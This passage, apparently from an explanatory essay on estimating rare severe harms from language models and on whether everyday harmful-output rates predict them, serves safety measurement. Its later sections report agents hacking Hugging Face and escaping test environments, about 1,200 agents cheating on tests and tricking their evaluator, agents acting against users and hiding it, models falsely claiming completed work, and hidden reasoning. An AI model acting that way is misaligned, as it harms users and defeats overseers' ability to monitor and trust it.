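3. They weighted each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

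If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful response, the researchers give that response a weight of 1/1,000. Very uneven weights make the estimate unstable, so they could also have the copy write only the opening of each response and the original write the rest.

On the 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 samples generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary ones. Overall, Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and say 500 are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. This would greatly reduce the compute needed for the first step of the tail method, without relying on a fixed sentence.

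The evidence is weaker for the rarest harms. If a request has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the 10,000 ordinary samples would contain only one on average, which is too few to judge an estimate's accuracy well. The comparison also left out requests whose samples contained no harmful responses. One of the published estimates is 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check with any feasible amount of ordinary sampling.

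Angell and colleagues then had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about spreading prejudice, the most effective rewording raised Phi-4's estimated elicitation probability from about one in a million to 19%. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when other people word the same request differently.

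Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested a similar method on events as rare as one in a billion whose probabilities they could establish independently. They retrained a copy of the model to make the event more common. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they needed 128 samples per estimate after retraining. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the established probability. This is much better evidence of accuracy at such low probabilities, but some of the events, such as the presence of certain tokens, are easier to define and check than harm.

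Both methods require access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use them on most commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and responses. It divides a rare event into more common stages. For example, if 10% of prompts produce a long response, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long response is 0.1%. At each stage, the method looks for new prompts similar to the ones that produced the longest responses.

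Eshra and colleagues used this method to study excessively long responses from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. The method suits length because length varies by degree, whereas a yes-or-no harm label doesn't show when a prompt is getting closer to a failure. The prompts were artificial strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results are reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

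### When the estimates fail

Tail extrapolation fails if the line bends beyond the range of the test. In the earlier example, suppose safety training keeps every prompt's elicitation probability at or below one in 1,000. The forecast of one in 60 for 100,000 prompts would be about 17 times too high, and the ten points used to fit the line might show no sign of that limit.

The forecast can be more dangerously wrong when the sample misses a kind of failure entirely. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 uses an unusual format that makes the model fail 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts would have a 98% chance of containing no such prompt, in which case the forecast for 100,000 prompts would still be one in 60. But the deployment would have an 86% chance of including at least one. The forecast is wrong even though the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution.

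Importance sampling can find this failure if the tester includes many prompts in that format. Otherwise it can miss the failure too. Altering the model doesn't necessarily help, because the altered copy may produce one kind of harmful response very often and another hardly ever. Yang and colleagues warn that an estimate can collapse in this way even when the copy produces many more failures than the original.

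Grader error limits every method that labels responses, because false alarms can far outnumber failures this rare. Importance sampling can then give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity unless people check the flagged responses.

Users cause a different problem when they change their prompts in response to the model. Suppose a prompt has an elicitation probability of 50% but makes up only one in 10 million requests. It contributes 0.005 harmful responses per 100,000 requests. If someone posts it online and its share grows to one in 10,000 requests, it contributes 5 per 100,000, although the model hasn't changed. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecasts on live traffic. This would help with gradual changes, but a prompt that spreads quickly could cause much of its harm before the next forecast.

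## Whether everyday rates say anything about severe harms

Tail extrapolation and importance sampling are methods for estimating how often severe failures occur. A simpler approach is to assume that a model with a lower everyday harmful-output rate is also less likely to contribute to a catastrophe. People often make this assumption without stating it when they call a model "safer" because its rate has fallen.

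The argument assumes that common and severe failures share causes within the model, and that those causes also produce violations in ordinary traffic, where a grader can count them. If both are true, a lower everyday rate would indicate a lower risk of severe harm.

The same cause could produce both everyday and severe harms. If training rewards a model for appearing to succeed, the model may tell a user that it ran a test when it didn't. In a job with higher stakes, the same habit could lead it to conceal a dangerous error. Correcting the habit would make both failures rarer.

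Besides the two premises, the argument requires that the everyday rate fell because the shared causes weakened, and that no other cause of severe harm grew in the meantime. In the invented figures below, a shared cause accounts for 40% of an old model's everyday violations and half of its severe failures.

| Model | Everyday violations per 100,000 responses | Severe failures per billion responses |
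|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 shared + 60 other = 100 | 5 shared + 5 other = 10 |
| New model with all everyday causes halved | 20 + 30 = 50 | 2.5 + 5 = 7.5 |
| New model with only the other everyday causes reduced | 40 + 10 = 50 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| New model with all everyday causes halved, but new abilities | 20 + 30 = 50 | 2.5 + 10 = 12.5 |

All three new models have half the old model's everyday rate of harmful outputs. Compared with the old model, one has a quarter fewer severe failures, one has the same number, and one has a quarter more.

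### The agreement between WildChat and Petri

The most direct evidence for a link comes from Sheahan and Carroll, who had 15 models from four developers reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 Thinking then judged whether each reply contained any misaligned behaviour. The researchers gave it no list of violations, because developers disagree about what a model should be allowed to say.

They compared the results with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial multi-turn conversations to look for high-stakes misbehaviour, such as deception, help with misuse and attempts to escape oversight. Across the eleven models with both kinds of score, the rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order. Moving one model two places in an otherwise identical ranking would produce these figures.

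The agreement is surprisingly close, given that WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary chats and Petri is an audit designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and are unsure which is correct. Behaviour on WildChat may reflect a broad safety trait that also affects how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Or common failures, such as making things up or complying too readily, may largely determine Petri's overall score. The agreement would then show that both methods measure a model's general quality, and it would be weak evidence about severe failures.

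A model can score better than another on an audit that simply counts flagged conversations, even if its severe failures are more common. Suppose model A has an ordinary fault in 30% of conversations and a severe one in 1%, while model B has an ordinary fault in 10% and a severe one in 2%. If no conversation contains both, the audit flags 31% of A's conversations and only 12% of B's, although B's severe failures are twice as common.

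The rankings could also agree because developers improved everyday and high-stakes behaviour over the same period by separate means. Sheahan and Carroll found similar trends over time in the two sets of scores. If newer models do better on both, the rankings will match even if fixing one kind of failure doesn't reduce the other.

The data also has weaknesses. The researchers inferred some of the model names on the Petri chart from release dates. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge reversed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs among the 15 models, but o3 is also from OpenAI and could share the bias. The match with Petri is somewhat reassuring, since Anthropic's researchers had no obvious reason to favour OpenAI.

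The correlation was much lower when Sheahan and Carroll compared WildChat with real deployment. They ranked five OpenAI models in each of 18 categories, once by WildChat rate and once by deployment rate, and the average correlation between the rankings was 0.57. This isn't directly comparable with 0.973, because five similar models are harder to rank than 11 from different developers, and rates for single categories are noisier. Still, the 0.973 correlation is probably due in part to large differences between the models.

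Earlier evidence for a common safety trait is also limited. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, models that resisted jailbreaks better also tended to be safer on AgentHarm. But both tests use harmful requests, so the result supports a shared cause among different kinds of misuse but doesn't link misuse to everyday failures.

### Severe harms that ordinary traffic can miss

Severe misuse may depend on a few determined people. Suppose 20 people each make 500 attempts to get instructions for a weapon, among a billion requests from everyone else. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, they add about 0.01 violations per 100,000 responses to the overall rate, too few to notice. But each person has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. If the developer halves the chance per attempt to 0.5%, each person's chance falls only to 91.8%.

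A more capable model can also give working instructions where its predecessor gave useless ones. The risk could then rise from negligible to serious even if the new model answered fewer requests for such instructions and its everyday rate of harmful outputs fell.

Kaur argues that claims about catastrophic risk mainly concern deliberate attacks, which samples of ordinary use don't adequately represent. This is a strong objection to using WildChat to estimate the danger from skilled attackers. It is weaker for harms a model causes without anyone asking for them.

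Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest oversampling risky conversations, but warn that this won't work if the failure depends on a new ability that the old conversations don't bring out. For example, a sample of text chats can't show how a model will behave when it first gets control of a company's servers.

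A cause of severe harm may be present in ordinary traffic without leading to violations that a grader can recognise. Williams and colleagues warn that future models might omit important steps from their written reasoning or learn to hide their intentions, which would make deception harder to detect.

Some severe events happen outside user traffic. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a case in which OpenAI agents being tested spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic has reported similar incidents in which agents escaped their test environments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

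No ChatGPT user's request led to the Hugging Face attack, so the attack wouldn't change a harmful-output rate for ChatGPT. But it doesn't disprove the shared-cause argument. *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents worked together to cheat on their tests and tried to trick the automated system that evaluated them. This resembles some failures in ordinary use, such as a model falsely claiming to have completed a task. The same kind of training might encourage both, though the resemblance alone doesn't prove it.

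### Minor accidents and major ones

Safety engineers have argued about a similar inference for decades. In 1931, H. W. Heinrich, a pioneer of accident prevention, estimated that of every 330 workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. He also claimed that accidents without injuries usually have the same main causes as major injuries. Many safety managers concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce serious ones by the same proportion.

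*New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention* (Krause, 2010) separates several assumptions behind the triangle, including that injuries become less frequent as they become more severe and that injuries of different severity have the same causes. There is good evidence for the first. *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) reports that the pattern appears in the accident statistics of most countries and of the European Union. But this doesn't show that the causes are the same, just as colds being much more common than heart attacks doesn't mean that curing colds would prevent heart attacks.

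Heinrich's evidence for shared causes was poor. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, reports that nobody could find Heinrich's original data. In the first edition of his book, Heinrich wrote that all 330 accidents had the same cause. In later editions he instead described them as "of the same kind", and then also as involving the same person, without explaining either change. His "major" injuries included any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation official, and most were not even fractures, so the top of the triangle never represented catastrophes.

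Manuele also cites American insurance data showing that workplace injury claims became less common between 1999 and 2003, with smaller falls for expensive claims. The percentage fall for claims of $10,000 to $50,000 was about a third of the fall for claims under $2,000, and for claims above $50,000 it was about a fifth. This is evidence that serious injuries don't fall as fast as minor ones, but the two may still be linked, since expensive claims fell too. The cost of a claim is only a rough measure of how serious the injury was.

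In some workplaces, minor and fatal injuries seem to have had quite separate causes. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* quotes a former safety director at General Motors who noticed in the late 1980s that the hazards killing workers were unrelated to the sprains and strains in injury reports. He recalls that senior managers' belief in Heinrich's triangle made it hard to draw their attention to those hazards.

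In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. A panel led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, reviewed safety at BP's five American refineries. It found that before the explosion BP had mainly used injury rates to measure process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and leaks of dangerous materials (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). BP had wrongly taken its improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable.

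Injuries to individual workers often come from slips, falls and vehicle accidents. The panel thought these usually have very different causes from process accidents, which can involve corroded equipment or failed alarms. The panel didn't investigate what caused the explosion, so its finding concerns how BP judged the risk. By the time the panel reported, BP had begun to monitor several measures of process safety. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, also called for new safety indicators, as it explains in *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*.

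The panel still considered frequent events useful if they came from the same systems as the severe ones. The opening of a relief valve under high pressure may cause no damage but reveal a fault that could later cause an explosion. Such near misses are more relevant to the risk of an explosion than a sprained ankle is. But counting them can also mislead, as BP's figures for 2000 to 2005 show.

| Refinery | Reported near misses per year | Major incidents per year | Near misses per major incident |
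|---|---|---|---|
| Carson | 36 | 1 | 36 |
| Toledo | 48 | 1 | 48 |
| Whiting | 507 | 3 | 169 |
| Texas City | 1,263 | 2.33 | 541 |
| Cherry Point | 295 | 0.17 | 1,770 |

BP's Cherry Point refinery reported about eight times as many near misses as its Carson refinery but had one-sixth as many major incidents. The panel found an unusually open and trusting atmosphere at Cherry Point, which may have encouraged workers to report problems. It also thought BP's systems probably failed to record many near misses. A higher count can therefore mean better reporting, just as a more sensitive grader can raise a harmful-output rate. The figures don't adjust for the size of each refinery.

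The comparison with AI has limits. A slippery floor and a corroded pipe have little in common, but a chatbot's insults and its answers about nerve gas come from the same weights. Training that makes a model more careful could reduce both, so shared causes are more plausible in a language model than in a refinery. However, a model faces attackers who keep trying until they find a weakness, which a pipe does not. Harmful-output rates also count text, while injury rates count people who were hurt. Texas City is a good reason to test an indicator before relying on it, but it can't show whether everyday rates predict severe harm from AI.

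Manuele allows one exception, which is that frequent accidents can predict severe ones when they involve a high-energy source, such as powered vehicles or electricity. An AI developer could similarly sort everyday failures by the damage they might have caused in slightly different circumstances. An agent that deletes a company's database without permission would count as a serious warning even if a backup existed, while a rude reply would not. This sorting would still miss dangers that never appear in ordinary use.

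### Severe harms that are common enough to count

Everyday rates can track some severe harms directly. A bad reply to someone in a mental-health crisis could contribute to a death, and a widely used chatbot talks with many people in crisis every day. GPT-5.4's deployment rate of 3.7 self-harm violations per 100,000 responses means about 26 violations in a sample of roughly 700,000 responses. If those responses were independent, the standard error would be about 20% of the rate, and a sample ten times as large would reduce it to about 6%.

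At that rate, a service that gave 100 million responses a day would produce about 3,700 violations of the self-harm policy daily. Halving the rate would prevent about 1,850 of them a day if traffic stayed the same. The developer does not need an argument about shared causes, because it is measuring the failure it wants to reduce.

The developer needs to report self-harm violations separately. GPT-5.4's rate for sexual content was about 30 times its rate for self-harm, so even if self-harm violations doubled, the overall total would hardly change. Harmful-output rates also measure how often a model gives bad replies, not how many injuries or deaths result.

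Catastrophic harms may have no previous cases to count. If no one has ever used a chatbot to carry out a biological attack that killed thousands of people, nobody can check whether such attacks become less frequent when everyday violations do. Researchers have to use substitute measures, such as whether experts can extract working instructions for an attack from a model. Using the everyday rate to judge catastrophic risk then requires evidence that it predicts the substitute measure, and that the substitute measure predicts the actual harm.

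### Data that would decide the question

A better version of the Petri comparison would score severe and common misbehaviour separately. Researchers could then check whether WildChat rates predict the severe score among models with similar common scores, capabilities and release dates. Eleven models are too few for this, because detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% power would take about 30 even before adjusting for those differences. It would take more if models from the same developer tend to behave alike.

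An experiment could test for a shared cause more directly. A developer could train several copies of one model and give half of them extra training against common failures, leaving severe misbehaviour out of that training. Auditors who didn't know which copies had received it would then test all of them for severe misbehaviour. If the extra training consistently reduced severe failures too, that would be good evidence of a shared cause. If it reduced only the common failures, a lower everyday rate achieved this way would be little evidence of lower severe risk. The auditors would also need to check that any improvement didn't come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

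Incident records could show whether the same link holds outside experiments. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some in which they tried to hide what they had done. To turn such counts into rates, researchers would need to know how many tasks the agents performed and how closely anyone monitored them. They could then check whether models with higher rates of everyday failures also had higher rates of serious incidents.

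METR wants independent researchers to investigate the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models and examine their training data. If they traced an incident to a particular kind of training, they could look for that training's effects in ordinary conversations. Such investigations may be hard to trust completely. Mother Jones reports that the Hugging Face investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the records. They didn't notice it lying but weren't confident they would have.

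Kaur's proposed public collection of real attacks would let researchers compare attackers' success at severe misuse with each model's everyday rate, as long as the collection included failed attacks. Some harms would still be too rare to study this way. For those, she recommends that developers state that a clean test can't establish safety and identify the other evidence they are relying on.
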